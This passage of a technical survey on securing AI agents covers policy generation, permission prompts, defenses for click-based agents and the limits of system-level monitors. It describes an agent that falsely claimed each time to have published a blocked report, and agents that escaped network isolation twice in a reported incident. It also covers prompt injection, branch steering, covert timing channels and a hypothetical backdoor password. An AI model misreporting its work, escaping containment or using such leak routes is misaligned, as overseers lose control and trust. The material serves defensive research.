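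Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 handmade tasks involving files and email. Without a policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in all but one task, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test demonstrates the idea, but one planted email and so few tasks provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

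The exception in that test points to a basic limit. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the right policy depends on an email that the model isn't allowed to read. The developer can trust more context, which makes the policy more accurate but also gives attackers more influence over it. Progent, described earlier, handles this case by revising its policy during the task and asking for approval whenever a revision would permit more.

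The other limit is the model's understanding of what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca's guarantees assume a safe policy generator, and the email example shows how easily errors get in. The stated reason for the `send_email` rule is that the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list, but the pattern accepts anyone at `work.com`. It also doesn't require the address to end there, so `eve@work.com.example.net` would match. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons and constraints agree. A busy user who saw only the reason would probably approve this rule.

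UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for business agents now uses this approach. Administrators write rules in ordinary language, and an engine checks each proposed tool call against those rules and the user's intent, according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*. But this check can miss the effects of shell commands, because they may not appear in the call.

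### Answers to permission prompts

When no rule settles a case, most agents ask the user. In principle the user is the best source of policy, since only the user knows what they want, but people answer too many prompts with too little information. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that users push back when they can judge what they are being asked, though plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, is better evidence of approval fatigue, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of earlier prompts grew.

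Users also write rules to stop the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which also lets the agent run any command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are of all users or only of those who had created a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

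In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent still often approve at least one type of action without a close look, so general carelessness doesn't explain the habit. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative.

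Users approve harmful actions partly because the prompts are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The command `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. A system that runs commands provisionally could instead let the user decide whether to keep the result, such as the deletion of 300 files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should indicate whether an action can be undone.

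Another question in that study is what a refusal means if the agent then looks for another way to do the same thing. A user who refuses to let the agent run `rm` has refused one command, but may have meant to forbid the deletion by any means. To turn the user's answer into a policy, the system has to guess how broadly the user meant it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that asking people for general rules in advance did not solve these two problems. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, and a model reviewed the actions for another. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending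 or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. The group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people asked to approve each action, so fatigue can't fully explain the result. The three designs differed in several ways, and the study doesn't isolate the cause.

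People did better here than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because a purchase described in plain language is easier to judge than the fiftieth shell command of a session. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about replacing a monitor's refusals with questions to the user, which Sistla and colleagues suggest for some of Tether's false positives. Each question saves some legitimate work but gives the user another chance to approve an attack.

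### Rules from the agent itself

The agent can often best fill in a policy's missing details because it has already read the project and found the command that runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could translate policies into rules by giving Codex all 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce, along with their projects and a description of the rule language. Codex wrote a rule that ActPlane's compiler accepted for every policy, and only two policies needed a second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost $17, or about $0.028 per policy. They estimate that a software engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule.

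At that price, a project could have its rules rewritten whenever its instructions change. But a compiler checks only that a rule is well formed, not that it matches the meaning of the original instruction. As the reminder about `gqlgen` shows, a rule can compile and still be too broad. Badly translated rules also caused most of ActPlane's errors in the replay test described earlier.

It may seem odd to let an untrusted agent write the rules that restrict it. ActPlane makes this safe by allowing an agent to add restrictions but never to remove those it has inherited. Each group of processes belongs to a policy domain, and domains form a tree:

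policy(child) = policy(parent) + the child's own rules

Suppose the company's administrator loads a rule that keeps the server inventory off the network. The agent then starts a sub-agent to format reports and adds a rule that the sub-agent may write only in `/work/reports`. The sub-agent and any program it starts must obey both rules. If an injected instruction makes the sub-agent ask to drop the inventory rule, a checker in the kernel rejects the change. The checker also prevents the agent from creating a label that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule.

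Inherited rules are those loaded before the agent starts, and they bind it whether a person or another model wrote them. Rules that the agent adds later help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but a compromised agent can decline to add any, leaving only the inherited rules as protection.

The scheme can't correct mistakes in the administrator's rules. If the administrator left the inventory out of the rules, every domain below has the same gap. If a rule is too strict, the agent can't relax it and has to wait for the administrator to change it. Tether's required policies work similarly, but Tether also uses proofs and counterexamples to check whether the rules meet a stated invariant.

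### Does the rule mean what the sentence meant?

A proof of this kind compares two formal statements, but nobody can yet prove that either one matches the sentence a person wrote in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the missing condition mutual entailment, which means that the sentence and the formal policy must allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. Where they differ, the policy either permits an action the sentence forbids or blocks legitimate work.

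Ordinary language is ambiguous, so no program can check this condition directly. The paper breaks the problem into three parts. For example, suppose the company writes, "Don't share sensitive server information outside the company."

**Grounding** means connecting the words in the sentence to things on the machine. The inventory file is clearly sensitive, but a log that mentions one server's name may or may not be. "Outside the company" could include a cloud service that the company rents. Until somebody decides such cases, nobody can tell whether a policy matches the sentence. Labels record these decisions, so much of grounding consists of deciding which files and sites get which label.

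**Checkability** is how reliably a person or a model can judge whether the sentence and the rules agree. Even with every term defined, they may get it wrong. The open question is whether restricting how both are written would make that judgment reliable enough. For example, an administrator might fill in a fixed form, "Data from ___ may go only to ___", and the policy language might allow only rules of that shape. The company's sentence fits this form fairly well, but "do not take harmful actions" doesn't.

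**Synthesis** is the task of producing the policy. The paper calls for a translator with a limit on how far the policy can differ from the sentence it translates. Current systems offer no such limit. A low error rate on sample sentences wouldn't provide one, because a single wrong rule can expose the inventory every time the agent runs.

Even without a solution, translating a sentence into a written rule once has an advantage over having a model interpret it at every action. The written rule stays the same between runs, so a reviewer can find a mistake in it and correct it for all later runs. The company could also test a new rule on small cases with known answers, such as the two report uploads, before relying on it. Such tests can find errors but can't show that none remain.

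Synthesis also has to handle policy changes during the task. Suppose the user tells the agent halfway through to send the inventory to an outside auditor as well. The user may be entitled to make this change, so refusing it outright would be wrong. But it loosens the policy, and an attacker's email could contain the same request word for word. Under the paper's rule, outside content can never expand permissions by itself, so the system has to establish that the request came from the user and that the user has the authority to release the file. If it does this with another permission prompt, the decision again depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt.

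## What can be enforced when the agent acts through clicks and keystrokes?

Many applications have no command line, so an agent has to use them as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) lists 14 actions for such an agent, including clicking at a position, typing text, pressing keys and scrolling. None of these actions specifies what its effect will be. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

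Rules that allow clicks only at certain coordinates don't help much. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *ceLLMate* that a click at (246, 1023) can do different things on different sites, at different screen sizes and at different moments. Blocking a higher-level action doesn't help much either. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to a website, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

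### One click, several layers

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a colleague, Maria, that a report is ready. The agent opens the company's web-based chat, types the message and clicks "Send".

| Layer | What a monitor can observe | What a rule could test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | `left_click` at (912, 640) | The position |
| Pixels | A blue rectangle with the word "Send" | Its appearance, which other content can imitate |
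| Interface elements | An enabled button named "Send", in a conversation with Maria | The element and its surroundings |
| HTTP request | A request to post a message, with its recipient and text | The site, operation, recipient and text |
| System calls | The browser writes encrypted data to a connection | The process and the numeric address |

The third row relies on accessibility interfaces, which operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. *Tactile* (2026) explains that these interfaces can report a UI element's role, name, state and supported actions, though often incompletely.

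The controls at the bottom of the table can't easily distinguish sending the message from loading a picture. Kernel monitors such as AgentSentinel can detect that the browser is using the network, but not which button the agent pressed. Data labels don't help much, because a browser process that handles both confidential and public pages soon causes over-tainting, where public data is labeled confidential too. Sandbox rules can still keep the browser away from private keys and unlisted sites, but they can't distinguish a message to Maria from one to a customer in the same chat.

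### Rules on interface elements

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which is designed for typed tools, shell commands and graphical apps. CSAgent connects each screen element to the function it triggers. Its rules depend on what the user is trying to do. For example, if the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must name that file, and the file can't be one the system needs.

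Developers or administrators write these rules in advance, either by hand or from a language model's draft. When a task starts, a model works out the purpose from the user's request. Ordinary software then checks the rules before each action.

For graphical apps, a model first searches the source code for the routines that run when someone taps an element, and static analysis traces what those routines call. When the agent taps the screen, CSAgent finds the element at those coordinates, then looks up its function and the rules for that function. CSAgent can therefore check what a tap does against those rules, but only if the app's source code is available. The prototype's graphical support is for Android apps.

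On AgentDojo, which uses typed tools, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.0 percent. For the command-line and Android benchmarks, the researchers paired user requests with actions that didn't match them, and CSAgent wrongly allowed 0.11 percent of the command-line actions and 1.21 percent of the Android ones. These tests show that CSAgent can recognize a wrong action, but not how well it would work if the screen were deceptive. The paper's headline figure of 99.36 percent of attacks blocked is based on the geometric mean of the three rates, which favors the lowest. The ordinary average of the rates is 1.1 percent, which would mean 98.9 percent of attacks blocked.

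On the command-line and Android benchmarks, CSAgent reduced task completion by less than 5 percent and added less than 5 percent delay. On AgentDojo, tasks took 48 percent longer, and completion under attack fell from 53.8 to 35.5 percent. Gong and colleagues attribute most of that drop to tasks that depend on email or web content, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. In practice, CSAgent could ask the user instead of ending the task.

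*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a website's source code or help from its developers. For each button or link, a model receives the user's task, the element's own text and the parts of the page that enclose it. An instruction hidden in a product review elsewhere on the page therefore can't influence whether the agent may use the account settings. Software then disables the elements that the task doesn't require.

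In tests on copies of real websites, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent. It works only for agents that read a page's text and structure, not for those that use screenshots. It also can't prevent misuse of a button that the task requires, so an agent with permission to press "Send" could still send the wrong message.

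### Rules on the browser's requests

Meng and colleagues instead check HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to make a website do something. The agent can reach a button by many routes, but the site acts only when it receives the request. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, one request adds a key that gives its holder access to the user's account. A rule can block that request however the agent caused it.

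ceLLMate needs an "agent sitemap", a list of a site's requests and what each one does. The site's developers would normally publish it, along with policies such as "allow viewing the cart" or "allow purchases up to a set amount". A language model selects the policies that the user's task requires, without reading any web pages, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then enforces the selection.

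A request may lack some of the information needed to enforce a policy. On Amazon, for example, the cart total appears only on the page, so ceLLMate reads it from an element that the sitemap specifies. It can also count requests, because a limit of $50 per order would not by itself prevent two orders of $49.

In a test with 209 tasks, three language models selected exactly the right policies at least 94 percent of the time for each type of website. Meng and colleagues also wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully compromised agent on GitLab, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack required an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows that enforcement works when the policy is right. Page navigation took 7 to 15 percent longer with ceLLMate.

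ceLLMate doesn't judge the contents of a request it allows, so an agent with permission to comment on GitLab could put a secret in the comment. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, two-way connections that many sites use for live updates. If the company's chat sends messages that way, ceLLMate would miss the click on "Send".

Enforcement is even harder in desktop programs, because an agent editing a local spreadsheet may cause no web requests. The kernel can detect that the office program saved the file, but not whether the agent corrected one cell or deleted a year of accounts.

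### Plans fixed before the agent sees the screen

Another approach controls how the agent chooses its clicks. CaMeL-NOVA, by Foerster and colleagues, uses two models. The planner receives the user's request but never the screen, and writes a complete program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise. The second model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions. A simplified plan for the message to Maria might be:

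```
screen = observe()
if verify(screen, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    click(find("button that rejects cookies"))
click(find("conversation with Maria"))
click(find("message box"))
type("The report is ready.")
click(find("Send button"))
```

Ordinary software runs this program. This guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the plan determines which actions can occur, in what order and under what conditions. An instruction on the screen to export the contact list never reaches the planner, and the program has no step that would carry it out.

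The guarantee doesn't cover the second model's answers to the program's questions. False content on the screen can make that model report a cookie notice that isn't there and so send the program down a branch it shouldn't take. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the answers with the page's underlying code and having another model check them, but neither method stopped it reliably.

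False content can also change where a click lands. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) made the system downvote one post instead of upvoting another in four of five runs, even though the program followed its planned steps. Control-flow integrity is therefore weaker for clicks than for typed tools. Putting `send_message("Maria", …)` in a plan determines the effect, while `click(find("Send button"))` determines only that a click will occur.

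Planning without seeing the screen also makes the agent less capable. On average, CaMeL-NOVA's plans had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for the typed-tool tasks in AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan was fallbacks that never ran.

The paper reports that CaMeL-NOVA kept up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31, or 28 percent, on the first. The first-attempt figure is a better guide to everyday use, because a user can't always undo a failed attempt and start again. Stronger planners did better, so newer models may narrow the gap.

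### Combining plans with rules on requests

COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), has the planner also specify which sites, operations and values each branch of a fixed plan may use. Proxies then check the resulting web requests and MCP tool calls against these limits. In the example, false screen content might lead the agent to the wrong conversation, but the proxy would refuse a message to anyone except Maria.

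The researchers built a benchmark for such attacks. With a fixed plan alone, 89.5 percent of the attacks that could be run against it succeeded, while COBRA blocked all 199 in the full set. COBRA also kept 97 percent of the earlier system's performance on the benchmark's harmless tasks. But an attack counted as successful only if the action violated the limits in force, so the result measures enforcement more than whether the planner chose the right limits.

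COBRA also completes fewer tasks, as systems that plan in advance usually do. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent as an ordinary agent and 38.8 percent when it filled both of COBRA's roles.

### Declaring the intent of each action

Secure-CUA, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, plans one step at a time. A browser extension first hides untrusted parts of the page, such as customer reviews. The model then declares its next action, for example "type this review into the Description field", without reading the review. Another model finds the field on the masked screen, and software then inserts the review's text. The text therefore can't change the action or where it takes place.

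Because the planner gets a new view of the page at each step, it doesn't have to anticipate every screen. On 400 web tasks, Secure-CUA completed 53.6 percent on average, compared with 55.1 percent for an unprotected agent and 13.2 percent for CaMeL-NOVA's approach. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

These runs contained no attacks. Choudhary and colleagues base their security claim on a proof, which assumes that the system hides everything an attacker controls and finds the right target in what remains visible. They wrote the rules for hiding content by hand, and the prototype covers only websites.

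A policy can test the action an agent declares, but the system must still check that the click matches the declaration. In *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026), a guardrail separately classifies the image around the click target and the agent's stated reasoning. The screen can also change between the decision and the click, so the software in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) checks whether the target element or the window layout has changed just before it sends the input, and rejects the action if so.

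*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that the user specify the result instead, by listing which facts in the application must change and which must stay the same. For example, the user could require one new message to Maria and no other changes. This works whatever steps the agent takes, but a check on the final state comes too late to stop a message from going to the wrong person.

### Permissions and typed tools from the application

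Websites could also publish rules for agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file that can forbid clicks on certain elements, require a person's confirmation or limit posts to ten an hour. Compliance is voluntary, as with the `robots.txt` files that guide search engines. A harness could enforce such a file, but the rules would express what the site's owner wants, which may differ from what the user wants.

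Enforcement based on published descriptions of a site's operations has stronger test results. Zingrillo and colleagues ran COBRA against 19 attacks that attempted unauthorized requests. When COBRA was given only a list of sites the agent could visit, it blocked the five attacks that involved another site, but all 14 on the same site succeeded. With sitemaps describing the operations on GitLab and Reddit, it blocked all 19. The researchers also generated sitemaps automatically by crawling websites, but without human revision, these covered every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks. Site owners could produce better sitemaps, though those who depend on advertising may not want to make it easier for agents to visit.

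The most direct remedy is to replace clicks with typed tools such as `send_message(recipient, text)`, for which per-tool rules work fairly well. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) concluded that programs written in advance could handle every task in a popular set of web tasks, and that 81 percent of the tasks wouldn't require a language model while the program runs. But this approach requires tools with known effects, which most websites don't offer. The web standards body W3C is drafting a standard called WebMCP that would let pages provide such tools, but *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) identified structural security flaws in the draft.

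Even with typed tools, a check on the call can't detect an attack in which the call is identical to a legitimate one and the server does something harmful with it. This was true of 13 of the 1,223 attacks through malicious tool descriptions in COBRA's tests. The other 1,210 changed the agent's choice of tool or its arguments, and COBRA blocked all of them.

A rule on a typed tool doesn't block other ways to perform the same action. If a rule blocks `send_message` for an outside recipient, the agent may still be able to click "Send" or run a script that contacts the same service. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose registering every route to an effect, whether graphical, command-line or typed, and checking each one again just before the effect occurs. Approval for one route doesn't carry over to another. In tests on 1,732 scenarios, their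 reference implementation behaved as specified, but the design's guarantees cover only registered routes.

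## What can monitoring of system effects not prevent?

Even if a company registered every route to an effect and checked each one just before the effect occurred, some harm would still get past its monitor. Some of that harm would get past any monitor for mathematical reasons, while better engineering would help with the rest.

| Cause | Example | Can better engineering remove it? |
|---|---|---|
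| The policy depends on what would have happened in other runs | An unchanged public file reveals a secret | No, though a stricter policy can take its place |
| The harm is in the meaning of permitted content | The agent weakens the password check in code it may edit | Not by monitoring effects, but tests and reviewers can catch some of it |
| An approved destination receives the wrong data | A status report contains a secret | Mostly for fixed messages, much less for free text |
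| The effect happens elsewhere or later | A nightly job runs the agent's script | Yes, if the company controls the other system |
| The monitor misses an action or has a flaw | A shared service makes requests for the agent | Each known gap, but nobody can be sure of having found them all |

### Policies that no monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it can only watch a program run and stop it. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating-system defenses work this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different data. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

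- Each run complies or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing it does later can make it compliant.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. A ban on connecting to unlisted hosts is one, because the violation happens at the moment of connection. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this. It starts in a state that permits sending, and the first file read switches it to a state in which it stops the program if it tries to send. Tether works the same way, but its state includes a label for every file.

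If a rule requires the agent to eventually delete its temporary files, the agent never reaches a point where it has broken the rule, because it could still delete them later. Schneider describes the same problem with availability. A policy that nobody may wait forever for a resource can't be a safety property, but it can be if it sets a maximum waiting time. Even a deadline may not make a rule enforceable. If the agent has an hour to delete the files and doesn't, a monitor that can only stop the agent can't get them deleted.

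Strict secrecy doesn't meet the condition that each run can be judged on its own. In the earlier example of an implicit flow, an unchanged public file reveals that the company doesn't own a certain server. It reveals this only because the file would have changed in a run where the company did own the server.

A strict definition of secrecy therefore has to compare runs. One version, called noninterference, requires this of every two possible runs *s* and *t*:

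if public inputs(*s*) = public inputs(*t*), then public outputs(*s*) = public outputs(*t*)

Changing only the secret data must not change anything an outsider can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of such policies in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it can describe how runs relate to one another.

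A monitor can still prevent these leaks by enforcing a stricter policy. For example, it could forbid all public output once a script has opened the inventory, and ensure that the lack of output reveals nothing. As Schneider points out, a stricter policy may block runs that broke no rule, and the strictest policy blocks every run. Labels are a compromise, since they cause over-tainting and still miss the unchanged file.

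In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a related difficulty, the confinement problem. A program that handles confidential data may leak it through features of the machine that were not intended for communication. For example, it could keep the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and stay idle for one second to signal a 0, while another program measures how fast the machine responds. Sending a 256-bit encryption key this way would take just over four minutes. A system-call monitor could not block this, because ordinary calculation requires no system calls. Giving each program its own machine or a fixed share of the processor makes such channels slower or harder to use, but it is very difficult to show that none remain.

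An attacker using ordinary prompt injection has little need for hidden channels, because approved websites are usually much easier to exploit. Hidden channels matter more if the agent itself is trying to leak data and controls another program that can observe the signal.

### Harm in content the agent may write

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website's login page. The agent fixes the fault but also adds a password that works for every account. Monitoring system effects can't distinguish this from an honest repair, because in both cases an editor writes to a source file that the task requires it to change. Labels that track secrets don't help either, because no secret has moved.

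Sistla and colleagues estimated that, among the runs excluded from Tether's main test, 28.2 percent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena required a judgment about content. The wording suggests that these are shares of the excluded runs that could still be replayed, not of all runs. Both benchmarks contain planted side tasks, so the percentages don't measure how common such harm is in everyday work.

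Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can handle these runs, which is true of monitors whose rules concern only files, permissions and data flows. If someone wrote down exactly what a login page must do, a test could check the new code against that description, but few projects have specifications that complete. The researchers suggest adding a trusted language model that reads the content and classifies it as an abstract action, such as weakening a login check, which a formal rule could then forbid. The guarantee would hold only if the model classified the code correctly, so adding the model would bring back the uncertainty that Tether was designed to avoid.

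### An approved destination can receive the wrong data

Singh and Srinivasa, who ran the November 2026 experiments with status reports described earlier, also studied how several defenses work together. A guard checks the agent's tool calls, including the destination of each web request. The agent's programs run in a sandbox without network access. Because the agent needs to upload reports, a mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests the guard approves.

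The researchers compared five setups on two sets of tasks, with 110 and 300 runs. A run counted as harmful if a secret reached either of two test servers, the agent contacted the unapproved server, or a protected file changed.

| Setup | Harmful attack runs, smaller set | Harmless runs completed, smaller set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
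| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for lines from the secret file | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm, but it also blocked every upload the user wanted. The mediator let those uploads through, along with secrets, because the guard had approved the address without checking the contents.

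The mediator can make the system more permissive because it opens a second route to the network, which the sandbox doesn't control. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to do something for a requester who shouldn't be able to do it. This is consistent with Schneider's result that several monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. By that result, adding a monitor that only checks requests can't make a system more permissive.

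The line check's two failures in the larger set, described earlier, occurred in repeat runs of the same task. The check also missed the secret in a separate test, where the agent encoded it in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Allowing only approved text is much stronger, and it blocked both attacks in the test described earlier. But the rule accepted four exact messages, so an agent could convey two bits per upload by choosing among them. With unlimited uploads, it could send a 256-bit key in 128 uploads. Limiting the number of uploads would make this impractical. However, nobody can list the acceptable messages in advance if the agent's job is to write emails or describe software faults. A label rule would catch encoded secrets, but it would also cause over-tainting.

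Singh and Srinivasa also ran each combination only twice, and their attacks didn't adapt to the defenses. They used their own mediator, and a commercial one might inspect contents.

### Effects in other systems or at a later time

A database usually runs as a separate program that started before the agent did. When the agent sends it a query, a kernel monitor can detect the connection and the data sent over it, but correcting one customer's address and deleting the whole customer table may look alike at that level.

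Scheduled jobs cause a different problem. If the agent adds a script to the machine's nightly schedule, the system's scheduler starts it hours later, with the scheduler's permissions and outside the agent's sandbox. Code can also run on another machine, such as a company's continuous-integration server, which automatically builds and tests each new version of its software. *AgentBouncer* acknowledges that an attack step may not appear unsafe if it takes effect only when such a job runs the code.

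A monitor can block access to these systems. Sistla and colleagues added rules to Tether that block background commands, schedule changes, connections to common databases and direct access to database files. With these rules, Tether could intercept a further 36.3 percent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 percent in LinuxArena. But the rules don't distinguish harmful queries from useful ones, so an agent maintaining a web shop would have to ask permission constantly or do without the database.

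Better solutions would extend enforcement to the other system. Sistla and colleagues propose tracing everything in a container, including its background services, and translating database queries into actions that can be checked against a policy. A company can also give the agent a database account that can't delete tables, and run its nightly and integration jobs in their own sandboxes. None of this works for a service that somebody else runs, because the company controls only what it sends there.

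The recipient may also be another agent. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns that agents connected by email, chat and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one system to the next. An injected instruction could make an agent forward it to other agents. Each message might comply with the sender's policy, and separate sandboxes wouldn't prevent the spread if the agents are supposed to exchange messages. A monitor on the receiving machine could still limit what the next agent does, but Tether's labels cover only one agent's run, and Sistla and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work.

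### When the agent gets around the monitor

These limits apply even if the monitor works as designed, and it may not. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents in the incident described earlier got around their network isolation a second time after the company rebuilt the shared package service.

A pessimistic view is that containment will fail against any sufficiently capable agent, because the agent can search for flaws faster than people can fix them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) supports this view by quoting someone who tested GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and that even an ordinary feature like a display adds to the risk.

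*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead blames gaps in this particular containment and argues that defenders can build on earlier repairs. If a repair only removes permissions, and the enforcement is otherwise correct and unchanged, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. This also follows from Schneider's theory, because forbidding more runs can't violate a safety property.

The incident is consistent with both readings, because it shows that agents will find and use a gap but not whether they would have escaped from a system without that gap. But nobody has demonstrated a system of that size without gaps, and the second escape suggests that repairing known flaws is not enough. Both readings are reasons to give agents fewer shared services and run them behind smaller interfaces. They also suggest that if an agent is good at finding software flaws, a monitor that shares its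 kernel should not be the only barrier around it.

### How to test a monitor fairly

A monitor's log is a poor measure of what the monitor prevented. AgentSentinel, for instance, often killed a process only after the attack had taken effect. In some cases, the attacker received a truncated request carrying stolen data. Someone counting killed processes would have counted all of these as successful defenses.

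Singh and Srinivasa therefore measured effects separately from the controls. They put a new random token in the secret file for each run, recorded what arrived at their test servers, and compared the protected files before and after. Their detector still missed three disclosures in the test with encoded secrets, which they found only by decoding the messages afterwards. The agent's own account was even less reliable. When the exact-text rule blocked its four uploads, the agent claimed each time that it had published the report.

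A fair test also needs harmless tasks that require the capabilities the monitor restricts. In the smaller set, only one of the four harmless tasks involved an upload, so 75 percent of the harmless runs succeeded in the sandbox even though it blocked every upload. This success rate depended almost entirely on how many networked tasks the researchers had chosen.

Failed measurements should be counted separately. In an 80-run test of a commercial-style guard that used a language model as judge, the judge failed to return a usable verdict in 12 attack runs. A later replay suggested that it had run out of space for its answer. The guard blocked the affected calls by default, but the researchers left these runs unscored. When the guard, sandbox and mediator were used together, five of the 12 attack runs were unscored, and two of the other seven caused harm. If all five unscored runs had also caused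 harm, the total would have been seven of 12.

A result of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. If none of 14 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limit falls to 8 percent if none of 36 succeeds, and to about 0.9 percent for Tether's 344 blocked attack runs. These limits hold only if the attempts are independent, and they don't apply to new kinds of attack.

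The difference between rates per action and per run, explained earlier, can reverse a comparison. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.42 percent of harmless tool calls, a lower rate than Tether's 4.7 percent of harmless runs. But in a run with 39 harmless calls, as in one of the *AgentBouncer* paper's examples, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be 1 − 0.9658³⁹, or about 74 percent, if the errors were independent. Most of those refusals do no damage, and the chance of at least one call failing because of the monitor would be about 9 percent. Both figures are rough, since the same command tends to cause the same refusal and the errors are therefore probably not independent.

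Finally, benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary work does, so they can't show what share of a monitor's alarms would be real. If *p* is the share of runs that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the monitor catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The earlier estimate for Tether assumed one attack in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 agent runs a month would face ten attacks, and the overall rates that Sistla and colleagues measured give these results for all three monitors:

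| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless runs blocked, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 10 | About 470 | 2.1% |
| Auto mode, default rules | About 9 | About 969 | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, Tether's policy | About 9 | About 350 | 2.5% |

The last monitor has the highest share of real alarms, but it would miss about one attack a month, while Tether would miss none. If one run in 100 were an attack, about 18 percent of Tether's alarms would be real. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether's false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.7 to 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be real.

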